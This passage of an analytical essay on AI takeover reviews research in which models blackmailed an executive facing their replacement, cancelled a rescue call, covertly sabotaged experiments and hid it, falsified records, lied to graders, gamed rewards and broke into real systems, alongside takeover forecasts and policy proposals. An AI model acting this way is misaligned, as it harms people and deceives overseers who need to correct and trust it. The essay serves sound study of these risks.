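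*The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, an essay on whether humanity's survival would be good overall, takes the problem of cruelty seriously. If we simply extrapolate from the present welfare of humans, farmed animals and wild animals, it is unclear whether we should want sentient life to spread to other planets. A reader persuaded by this might be relieved that people in the reserve can't leave Earth.

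But the AI would be using those planets. If it gave animals and digital minds no weight, it could make them suffer as a side effect of its other activities. The essay offers some reassurance by arguing that future agents will probably care about things that people value or are neutral about, and are very unlikely to want exactly what people think is bad. If this applies to AI, the reserve is probably surrounded by something pointless, and seldom by something designed to be horrible. However, the argument is equally reassuring about our own descendants, who might also try to prevent any suffering they found. People have sometimes ended cruel practices, such as legal slavery, although it took them a very long time. People in the reserve could still close the farms on Earth, but they could not help anyone elsewhere.

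None of this refutes the view that human expansion would cause more suffering than happiness and that the AI would cause very little of either. A person who holds that view should prefer the reserve to a future in which people settle the stars. Both this view and its opposite depend on two guesses about the far future.

Another objection is that most people have never had much influence over history. A medieval peasant could not choose her king, and a single voter today almost never decides an election. If everyone now had an equal share of influence, each survivor would lose one eight-billionth of the total, which few would notice. But humanity as a whole would lose all of its influence, and its collective decisions affect everyone.

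Carlsmith acknowledges that the most powerful actors have usually been groups, such as countries and companies, rather than individuals. He adds that these groups still depend on human abilities and are guided by human values in important ways. The peasant's king never asked her opinion, but he needed her labour, ate bread, feared the plague and hoped his grandchildren would inherit a rich country. The AI in the reserve shares none of these needs or concerns. The peasant's descendants also eventually got the vote, while people in the reserve would have no comparable prospect. The objection is more persuasive if the alternative to AI rule is permanent rule by a few people with obedient AI systems, since nearly everyone else would then be powerless either way.

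### What the living lose and what later generations lose

For people alive at the time, the reserve could be an improvement in many ways. Hundreds of millions of people go hungry today, and in the reserve they would have enough food. They would be subject to a master they could not resist. That would also be true under a friendly superintelligence, but here they would have less reason to trust it. They would also lose whatever they had hoped to contribute to beyond their own lives. An engineer who had spent thirty years on spacecraft to carry settlers to Mars would lose a great deal, while a farmer who wanted to leave good soil to his daughter might lose almost nothing. For most people, these losses would probably be smaller than those of a major war, so "existential catastrophe" is a poor description of what has happened to them.

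It is harder to say what people born after a takeover have lost. A takeover would change who met whom and when they had children, so a girl born in the reserve a century later would never have existed without it. She therefore can't say that she would have been better off if people had kept control. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Yet a person born into slavery can object to being a slave, even if her parents met only because someone had enslaved them both. Similarly, the girl could object that an AI she never chose forbids her to leave the planet, and that neither she nor anyone else can change this. Her objection would be just as strong if there were no other habitable world in the universe.

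Most of the loss that makes the reserve an existential catastrophe is the absence of the people who would have lived in the other hundred trillion homes, not the harm to her or to anyone alive at the takeover. Some philosophers think that a future without those people is enormously worse, even though it is worse for nobody. Others think that nobody has a reason to regret the absence of people who were never born. Someone with the second view can still think that the AI has wronged everyone who lives in the reserve, while considering a takeover that leaves eight billion people safe far less bad than one that kills them.

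## Tests in which AI models harmed people to reach a goal

The AI in the reserve and its reasons for taking the stars are imaginary, but researchers can test what existing AI models do when harming someone would help them reach a goal. They put a model in an invented situation, give it tools such as an email account, observe what it does, and read what it writes while deciding. These tests bear on the motive claim, that an AI can harm people without malice, because researchers can sometimes change the situation to find out whether the model does harm as a means to its goal or as an aim in itself.

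### Blackmail and a locked server room

The best-known test is *Agentic Misalignment*, which Aengus Lynch and others published with Anthropic in 2025. It covered 16 models from several developers. In the main scenario, a model works as an email assistant at a fictional company, with instructions to promote American industry. It reads company emails showing that the firm is abandoning that aim, that an executive will shut the assistant down and replace it that afternoon, and that the same executive is having an affair. The model can send messages without asking anyone.

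Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most capable model, used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so equally often, and models from OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek did so in about 80 per cent of runs.

The researchers then tested the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals separately. With only the threat, models still blackmailed the executive, though at very different rates. In another scene with only the conflict, models leaked confidential documents to a company whose aims matched their instructions. When the researchers removed both, the harmful behaviour mostly disappeared. This pattern suggests that the models did harm as a means to a goal, because a model that simply wanted to hurt the executive would have had the same reason to expose him in every version.

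In a third scene, the executive is stuck in a server room with too little oxygen and will die if the assistant cancels the automatic call for help. Most of the models cancelled the call in at least some runs. This resembles the earlier example of the factory AI that kills the engineers on their way to switch it off.

The models' written reasoning also suggests that they treated the executive as an obstacle, with no sign of hatred. Some models wrote that blackmail was unethical, then argued that the threat they faced left them no better option. Others argued that it served the company. This reasoning is weaker evidence than the models' behaviour, because a model's stated reasons may not match what produced the action. Adding instructions not to endanger people, or not to use private affairs as leverage, made harm less common but did not end it.

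### Contrived scenes and suspicious models

Critics say the scenes are contrived, and the researchers agreed. They knew of no such case in real use, and they called the server-room scene especially unlikely. They said they wanted to find possible failures before companies gave AI more authority. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) notes that the researchers also thought an artificial scene might make the behaviour look rarer than it would be in reality. That is possible, but nobody can tell from the scene itself whether it makes the behaviour look rarer or more common.

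A more specific criticism is that harm was the only way to protect the goal, so a model might have treated the scene as a puzzle with one solution. The researchers deliberately removed milder options to see whether models would choose harm over failure. They accepted that a real assistant would usually have other options. They also pointed out that the affair and the shutdown appeared close together in a short set of emails, so a model might have thought it was supposed to connect them.

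The rates therefore describe only the last step of a longer chain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a serious conflict arises in one deployment in 1,000, and that blackmail is the only way out in one in 100 of those. Even at the highest rate in the study, the chance of blackmail in any one deployment would be

0.001 × 0.01 × 0.96 ≈ 0.00001

or about one in 100,000. That would be rare for any single company, but a million such deployments would produce about ten cases.

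The models may also have suspected a test. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was being tested before acting, it blackmailed in 55 per cent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it concluded that it was a test. If it had blackmailed because it thought nothing was at stake, it should have done so more often when it concluded that it was being tested. But a model can write that a situation is real as part of playing a role, and Uuk and colleagues think role-play remains a viable explanation.

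Anthropic's later account gives some support to the role-play reading. heise's *Anthropic finds answer* quotes the company as blaming "internet text portraying AI as evil and self-preserving". On this account, the model had read many stories about machines that fight for survival and behaved like one of them. Role-playing wouldn't make the behaviour harmless, since the executive would still receive the blackmail message. It does complicate the question of motive, because a model that copies fictional villains could also copy their hatred of people, and so acquire the active wish to harm people that Greenblatt considered unlikely.

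### What newer models do in the same scenes

The 96 per cent figure is out of date. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. The company thinks the behaviour came mainly from pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and that later training failed to discourage it because that training was almost entirely ordinary chat, with no examples of the model using tools.

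Anthropic tried several remedies. Training a model on examples of good behaviour in scenes similar to the tests reduced the rate of harmful actions only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the model's reasoning about its values, the rate fell to 3 per cent. Training on different examples, in which a person faces a dilemma and the model gives advice, worked equally well with one twenty-eighth of the text. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

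The difference between these remedies matters more than the perfect scores, because a model can learn to behave well in one familiar scenario without becoming safer elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on similar invented scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. The advice examples don't resemble the test, so their success is better evidence of a general change.

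A little evidence comes from outside the company. In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) reran the blackmail and espionage scenes on four newer models and saw no harmful action in 48 runs. But if each run had a 5 per cent chance of a harmful action, there would be about a 9 per cent chance (0.95⁴⁸) of seeing none. Half the runs also used a prompt that made the model list everyone its decision might affect, and the scenes had been public for months.

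### New tests and real incidents

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used simulations to look for new failures in models from six developers. They found models sabotaging research, helping a user hide fraud, falsely labeling other models' work, and coaching people to disclose confidential information.

In the sabotage scene, a research assistant objects to an experiment that would remove an AI model's ability to say that it withdraws its consent, and the project leader overrules the objection. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. In one run it reported success and admitted the interference only when the leader questioned it directly. The other eleven models interfered covertly in only one of 220 runs. Open defiance was more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, intervened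 without permission in 13 of 20 runs but told the team.

In the fraud scenario, a company founder has paid himself $35,000 and wants the records changed to hide it. DeepSeek V4 tampered with them in all 20 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 13, apparently because the user asked. Claude Opus 4.8 did so once. In some other runs, GPT-5.5 used the founder's own laptop to warn his investors, although he had told it to stop.

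The labelling test gives the clearest evidence about motive. Lynch and colleagues showed models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an order, either to help cause distress to AI models or to help run a surveillance system. They asked each model whether Sonnet had followed its instructions, and the correct answer was always "no". When told that a "no" would be used to train future models not to refuse, Claude Opus 4.8 falsely answered "yes" 74 per cent of the time. When told instead that a "yes" would be penalised, it did so 3 per cent of the time.

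The transcripts and the correct answers stayed the same, so the difference must come from what the model expected its answer to cause. It lied to protect behaviour it approved of. Some Claude models still lied, though less often, when they could decline to answer. The comparison is stronger than most evidence of this kind because it doesn't depend on trusting the model's written reasons. Models from other developers gave fewer false answers, but the researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models were especially likely to defend.

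These motives are often rather decent, and many people might sympathise with a model that sabotages an experiment for the sake of other models or lies to prevent surveillance. But the model has still taken a decision away from the people entitled to make it. Sparrow's complaint about a friendly superintelligence applies here on a small scale, with the large difference that people can still correct or replace these models.

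These rates need the same caution as the earlier ones, because the researchers searched for scenes that would produce failures, partly by adjusting them to particular models. A low rate for another model may only mean that they had not found scenes in which it often fails. Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 34 to 74 per cent. In 12 of the runs, it wrote that it might be in a test. It covertly sabotaged the work in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to show whether suspicion affected its behaviour.

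A few cases have happened outside simulations. Lynch and colleagues mention an AI agent that submitted a change to matplotlib, which is widely used free software. When a volunteer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into accepting it. Nobody had threatened to shut the agent down, so self-preservation can't explain every case in which AI systems harm people.

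In other cases, harm was closer to a side effect. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as serious.

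In one of these incidents, the model had plenty of signs that it was attacking a real system. Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* reports that when researchers showed the evidence piece by piece to separate copies of the model, the copies recognised 79 per cent of it as pointing to a real system. During the incident, the model recognised 1 per cent in its reasoning. It continued even when researchers edited the transcript to make it plain that the system was real. The model was pursuing a task and explained away anything that might have stopped it. The suffering of the system's owners seems to have been neither its goal nor useful to it.

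### Models that behave well for a good mark

Training may give a model another motive. Developers improve many models by reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually automatic, scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The developers hope the model learns to do what they want, but it might instead learn to do whatever it predicts will score highly. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell which of the two the model has learned.

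Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing a task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other copy's said the reverse. They then gave each copy a programming task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

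| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. By the late stage, the model's honesty depended heavily on whether it thought honesty would be rewarded. The increase was smaller or less clear on some other tasks, and the models tested were unfinished versions that OpenAI didn't release. The finding still bears on motive, because a model like this may deceive its supervisor without any ill will towards anyone or any interest in its own survival.

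Good test results are also harder to interpret if a model might behave well only because it expects a grader's approval. Suppose there is a one in five chance that a new model is of this kind, and that such models pass every safety test, just as sincerely well-behaved models do. If the model passes, the chance is still one in five. Testing in unfamiliar situations may not solve this, because a model that is good at guessing what graders like could guess correctly there too. Cotra (2026) similarly writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the safety tests that companies report.

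Højmark and colleagues point out that a model which cares about approval for its own sake has nothing to aim for when there is no grader. A model that seeks approval only to protect some other goal would have no reason to please its graders once they lost influence over it. In both cases the model's good behaviour depends on people being in charge, so it provides little reassurance about what would happen after they lost control.

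### How reviewers judged the evidence in 2026

Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, such as self-preservation and strategic deception. They assessed whether each study measured the intended property, covered enough of it, and was realistic enough to support conclusions about real use. Overall, they judged loss of control to be "weakly plausible". That rating describes the quality of the evidence and is not a probability.

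Six of the eight properties, including self-preservation and deception, received the same verdict. The evidence was contradictory on whether models can copy themselves and survive without help, and it leaned against the claim that they understand their own situation. The studies covered models available up to the middle of 2025, so that last finding may already be out of date. The reviewers also admit that they favoured influential studies, which tend to report striking results.

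No study in the review was highly realistic, and studies of the most dangerous behaviour may never be, because researchers can't responsibly put a person in a room without oxygen to see whether an AI will call for help. A more convincing simulation is a better test of a model that can't distinguish it from reality, but more capable models may be better at recognising simulations.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's current models was low. The evaluation group METR assessed that claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave less credit to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate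 for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review, but METR says that the company redacted nothing and that none of the conclusions changed. Anthropic's own report notes that relevant abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models grow. If that happens, METR would lose its main reason for agreeing, and the perfect blackmail scores could not replace it. Anthropic says in *Teaching Claude why* that its checks cannot yet rule out a Claude model choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

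### From an office assistant to a superintelligence

In the server-room scene, models with no grudge against the executive chose an action that would kill him because his death would help them continue their work. Even if they were playing a role, the harm in the story served another goal. This supports the motive claim for killing as a means. Newer models behave better, but that doesn't undo the result, because one clear case is enough to show that something is possible. The scene gives little support to the claim that killing is likely.

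The models in these tests are also the weaker party. The executive can shut the assistant down, and the project leader can overrule the researcher's AI, so the model gains something by working against them, as an AI would in Bales's middle range. A superintelligence might have better options than blackmail, such as persuading the executive, copying itself elsewhere, or making itself so useful that nobody wanted to replace it. If it chose harm, it could also do far more damage, and people would be less likely to stop it. Even if we know how often a present model chooses blackmail when nothing else will work, we can't infer from that whether a far more capable system would choose harm or one of the alternatives.

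Above the middle range, the larger danger would be the side effects that Soares describes. These tests provide almost no evidence about those effects, because no model has ever been in a position to choose between expanding industry and keeping the planet habitable. Asking a current model what it would do might only produce the answer that the questioner seems to want.

People who know the tests well can therefore be fairly pleased with today's models and still fear later ones. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who worked on the 2025 study, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that most current language models seemed to him "pretty well aligned", but that he remained very worried about alignment in the future.

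## Public warnings about AI takeover, and what they ask for

Hubinger's fear is about models that nobody has built yet. In November 2026 Paul Christiano described a similar fear to a public audience and said it could come true within a few years. He was giving the Hinton Lectures, an annual series that Geoffrey Hinton hosts in Toronto, on three consecutive nights. Christiano helped invent the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and he had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation that September. In 2023 he had argued with Soares about whether an AI that cared slightly about people would keep them alive.

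### What Christiano means by takeover

Wells quotes the opening of the first lecture, where Christiano describes a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and being the ones who "call the shots", as humans now do on Earth. If a member of the audience or Donald Trump wanted to stop them, they would have no more success than an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. Trump is important to the example because a president, unlike most people, can stop an army, but after a takeover nobody could stop the AI systems.

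This definition doesn't require deaths or malice, so Sparrow's friendly superintelligence would fit it if the AI made the important decisions and nobody could overrule it.

Christiano's example shows how AI systems can come to act against people without hating them. According to Field's *‘Sock puppets’* (2026), Christiano described a Claude agent that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, was evaluating. To complete a challenge, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. Then it "ran into humans as an obstacle", as Christiano put it. It hid what it had done, broke into the email of the person who maintained the software, and created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the code. The maintainer was in the way of the agent's task, much like the executive in the server room.

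### His odds and their conditions

Christiano called the risk of a takeover within three years "high". He said it is "something like a coin flip" if companies build AI as fast as they can. He hopes the real risk is lower because governments may slow development, but he thinks it would still be exceptionally high.

Speaking as a private citizen in Patel's podcast episode *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano said the risk of an AI takeover in the next year looked more like 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and significantly more than 10 per cent if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. He also saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year unless development slows.

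These numbers are fairly consistent. A constant risk of about 21 per cent a year, which is significantly more than 10, would reach 50 per cent after three years. If a takeover required superintelligence, and the chance of superintelligence were one in three, a takeover risk above 10 per cent would mean that a superintelligence built at full speed takes over more than 30 per cent of the time. This is not especially pessimistic by his standards, since he thinks no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control a superintelligence.

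A third figure is harder to interpret because it covers far more than a takeover. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, quotes him as giving a "maybe 20 percent" chance that, within a year, misaligned AI stops people from going about life normally because they are dead, enslaved or suffering collateral damage. A failed takeover attempt that cut off a city's electricity for months would count, which may be why the number is twice the one he gave Patel.

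Wilkins objects that someone who believes all this shouldn't be on the board of an AI company, but that has no bearing on the odds Christiano gives. Christiano had also said in September that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as Gibbs reports in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (2026).

### What he says about deaths

Christiano's September statement was more specific than his remark in Toronto that many deaths were reasonably likely. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI新董事严厉警告：AI失控将是灾难性的，大多数人可能丧命* (2026), a Chinese news report, he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without much stronger alignment, and wrote that most people would then probably die. The Chinese word for "probably" can also mean "possibly", so it is not clear from the translation how confident he was.

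In a 2023 forum post about his views on "doom", he had put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent and the chance that most humans would die because of one at 11 per cent. On those figures, mass death after a takeover is about as likely as not, so his estimate was close to the threshold in the likelihood claim.

The remark that attracted most attention in November was that, for most people in the room, "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident". This sounds like a prediction that AI will kill most of them, but it needs much less. Cancer, the leading cause of death in Canada, accounts for about a quarter of deaths. If p is a person's chance of dying because of AI, cancer's share of what remains is about (1 − p)/4, so AI is the likelier cause when

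p > (1 − p) / 4

which means any p above 20 per cent. With a 50 per cent chance of takeover in a person's lifetime, AI would overtake cancer if takeovers killed 40 per cent of people on average. Someone could therefore agree with Christiano's remark and still expect most people to survive a takeover.

Wells's subtitle attributes to Christiano the claim that AI "will probably kill most of us", which is much stronger than "reasonably likely many people would die". Christiano also told the audience that a takeover would be terrible even if nobody died, because it would be "sort of the end of human sovereignty and self-determination". He accepts the value claim outright, but his statements about deaths leave the likelihood claim open.

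### Which danger each warning names

The best-known earlier warning was a single sentence from May 2023, signed by hundreds of researchers and executives. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, quotes it in full. The warning begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares this risk with pandemics and nuclear war. It mentions extinction but not loss of control. A signatory might fear only that terrorists will use AI to design a virus. Somebody who expects a takeover that leaves everyone alive would have no reason to sign.

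The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, mentions disempowerment and the loss of freedom, dignity and control, as well as extinction. It asks for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The requirement for public support has little to do with survival, since the public could still refuse a superintelligence that scientists were certain would hurt nobody.

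Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke only of control. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November, gives his core principle as "humans must always retain control over AI systems". His worry is that AI could soon improve itself without human direction. He wants countries to agree on four "guardrails", which he hopes to turn into a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027:

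- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Burnham had a political reason for leaving out extinction. The prime minister told a parliamentary committee that he did not want to alarm anybody or suggest "that all is doom", according to the transcript that the MP Liam Byrne published as *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). He also read out part of a letter from the AI Security Institute, whose staff believed, with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global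 action* (2026) reports that the institute also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems.

Burnham's first guardrail has two parts, and a friendly superintelligence could meet only one of them. It might do everything people wanted, but they could not step in if it stopped doing so. Burnham's wording is therefore closer to Sparrow's position than most warnings are. A dictator with obedient AI would still satisfy the phrase "humans must always retain control", but Burnham partly addresses this by adding that elected governments must shape AI's future.

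Even people who study the slow loss of influence often prefer to talk about extinction. Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre, quotes a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* who thinks AI could completely disempower humanity and people could then go extinct, quickly or gradually. He considers this perhaps more likely than not, and concludes that reducing the risk of extinction should be the overriding priority. He sees the two dangers as stages of one process, so a warning about extinction also covers disempowerment, but only for listeners who agree that disempowerment leads to extinction.

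### Surveys that ask about both in one question

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, which questioned 2,778 of them in October 2023. It asked for the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so the answers don't show which of the two dangers researchers think is more likely.

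*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent among the 1,321 people who answered this version. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers. IFLScience quotes the researchers as finding that between 41.2 and 51.4 per cent of respondents put the risk above 10 per cent, depending on the question's wording.

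The question combines the two outcomes, so the answers don't show how likely respondents think each one is. Three researchers could all answer 5 per cent while disagreeing sharply about P(D | L), the chance of mass death once people have lost control. The first might expect AI to kill everyone if it takes over, the second might expect it to keep everyone alive as subjects, and the third might think these equally likely.

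Because of the word "similarly", respondents also have to decide whether a given kind of disempowerment is as severe as extinction before counting it. Two people might expect exactly the same events, in which AI puts humanity in the reserve. One who thinks life there would be fairly good might answer zero, while one who thinks the loss of the stars is nearly as bad as extinction might answer 50 per cent. Their answers differ because they disagree about the value claim, but a reader of the results would probably think they disagree about what AI will do.

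*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent as of March 2026, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. Subtracting those 3 points from the researchers' 5 per cent estimate for extinction and disempowerment combined would not give the chance of disempowerment without extinction. The two groups contain different people, who answered more than two years apart, and the researchers' question had no end date.

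Individual experts' estimates are no easier to compare. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of "doom" from below 0.01 per cent for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to 99.9 per cent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and notes that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe. It gives Christiano's figure as 46 per cent, which in his 2023 post was the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in any way within ten years of building powerful AI. That figure was more than twice his estimate for takeover and more than four times his estimate for mass death through takeover.

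The researchers may also not have thought much about their answers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey, found that many AI experts had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. Someone who has never considered why an indifferent AI might spare people is unlikely to have a settled view of how often it would.

In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* described the results of a 2024 survey as "coming soon". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* has newer answers to an adapted version of the question, from people at a public event at Harvard. Their median before the event was about 50 per cent, ten times the researchers' figure. People who go to an event about existential risk are probably more worried than most, so their answers are weak evidence of what the general public thinks.

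It is even weaker evidence about which warning persuades people, because everyone answered the same combined question. A better experiment would randomly assign people to read either the 2023 sentence or Burnham's principle, then ask which policies they support. Until somebody does this on a large scale, both sides are largely guessing about whether talk of extinction gets people's attention or puts them off.

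### Why Christiano wants to slow down now

Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes Christiano as saying that developers should "probably slow down immediately" until they have built the means to slow down later. Christiano wants them to stop training bigger and smarter models while they improve their safeguards, but not to give up AI.

Much of Christiano's case for acting early rests on the risk that a rival country will steal American AI models or the methods for building them. An American company might get close to superintelligence, notice that its models are slipping out of control, and stop. A rival that has already stolen the models or methods can continue developing them. The United States must then either continue with something it considers unsafe or watch its rival do so. Christiano considers this one of the most likely routes to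 an extremely bad outcome.

He thinks such theft would be easy. In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) reports his claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently gained enough access to systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic to extract most of the companies' work on algorithms. He therefore wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, which he says would take months, possibly up to a year. He admits that few people share this view.

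The argument is strongest if rivals depend on stolen work. If they can make the same discoveries themselves, a pause by American companies alone would let them catch up, and the dilemma would return even without theft. The proposed treaty is meant to address this by including every relevant company and government, but it would be hard to negotiate. One objection to pausing now, used as the subtitle of Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), is that people still wouldn't understand what was at stake.

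Stopping AI may also require powers that people have good reason to distrust. Christiano points out that an AI resisting a shutdown could recruit human allies and confuse the public. If a government suddenly closed data centres and seized computers, ordinary people couldn't easily tell whether it was fighting an AI or using AI as an excuse. Suspicion of emergency powers normally helps protect people from domination by a state, but here it would help the AI. Independent inspectors with a public record of honest reports might reduce this problem, so Burnham's third guardrail could be useful for more than checking the companies.

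### Does it matter which danger people fear?

Patel's later episode gives some support to Greenblatt's view that the death toll should hardly affect what people do. In it, the AI researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagree about how well far more capable AI systems would treat people, but they agree that civilisation needs a workable plan and that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty is likely to be necessary.

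Whether Greenblatt is right depends on how bad it is to lose control and live. Let d be the share of people who die in a takeover, and let w be how bad disempowerment is for a survivor, on a scale where death is 1. The average loss per person is then

d + w(1 − d)

If only deaths matter (w is zero), preventing a takeover is 3.6 times as valuable when 90 per cent of people would die as when 25 per cent would. If w is one half, the loss is 0.95 in the first case and 0.625 in the second, so prevention is only about 1.5 times as valuable. People who care a lot about losing control can therefore mostly ignore the disagreement over how many people would die when they decide how hard to work on preventing takeover.

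The distinction matters more when choosing between different kinds of measure. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a takeover that kills half of the world's eight billion people, and a separate 20 per cent chance of a gradual loss of influence in which nobody dies. The table shows the expected benefit of three measures, in millions of deaths or their equivalent.

| Measure | Only deaths count | Losing control counts as half a death |
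|---|---|---|
| Cut the chance of takeover from 20 to 18 per cent | 80 | 120 |
| Cut the chance of gradual loss from 20 to 18 per cent | 0 | 80 |
| Cut the share who die in a takeover from 50 to 45 per cent | 80 | 40 |

Someone who counts only deaths should be indifferent between preventing a takeover and reducing the deaths from one, and should ignore measures that protect people's influence. Someone who also minds losing control would put prevention first, and would prefer protecting people's influence to reducing deaths. Including future generations would usually strengthen the case for prevention, since humanity could lose nearly everything beyond Earth in a takeover.

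Better security and a ban on superintelligence belong in the first row. They would do less about gradual disempowerment, because companies could keep replacing workers with the models they already have. Taxes on AI profits and wider ownership of AI companies belong in the second row, but neither would stop a superintelligence that could take control of the tax authority. Slowing down training helps with both dangers, since it also gives voters more time to act while governments still depend on taxing their wages.

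The third row gets less attention than the other two. Greenblatt notes in his Redwood Research post that measures that don't prevent an eventual takeover could still reduce deaths along the way, for instance if a weaker rogue AI would gain from a pandemic or other mass casualties. Stocks of protective equipment and faster vaccine production could then save many lives. They would be useless against an AI that later boiled the oceans, but they also protect against ordinary pandemics, so they may be worth having even if takeover is unlikely.

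*Argue about Risk Management Speed, not p(doom)* (2026), a forum post, suggests a different way to set priorities. It attributes the danger of a superintelligent model to three factors combined: the model could harm billions of people quickly, could differ greatly from its predecessors, and would be hard to alter once in wide use. This reasoning applies to both death and disempowerment, and it favours measures that keep mistakes reversible. It fits gradual disempowerment less well, because that harm could be slow and still become irreversible.

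For Sparrow, the distinction matters most if the work on safety succeeds. Suppose that countries ban superintelligence, and twenty years later researchers find a way to build one that would certainly be kind but that nobody could switch off. Someone who wanted the ban only to prevent extinction would no longer have a reason to keep it. Sparrow would keep it because people would still have a master, and Burnham's first guardrail would also rule the system out. Until then, the two groups could campaign together without noticing that they wanted different things.
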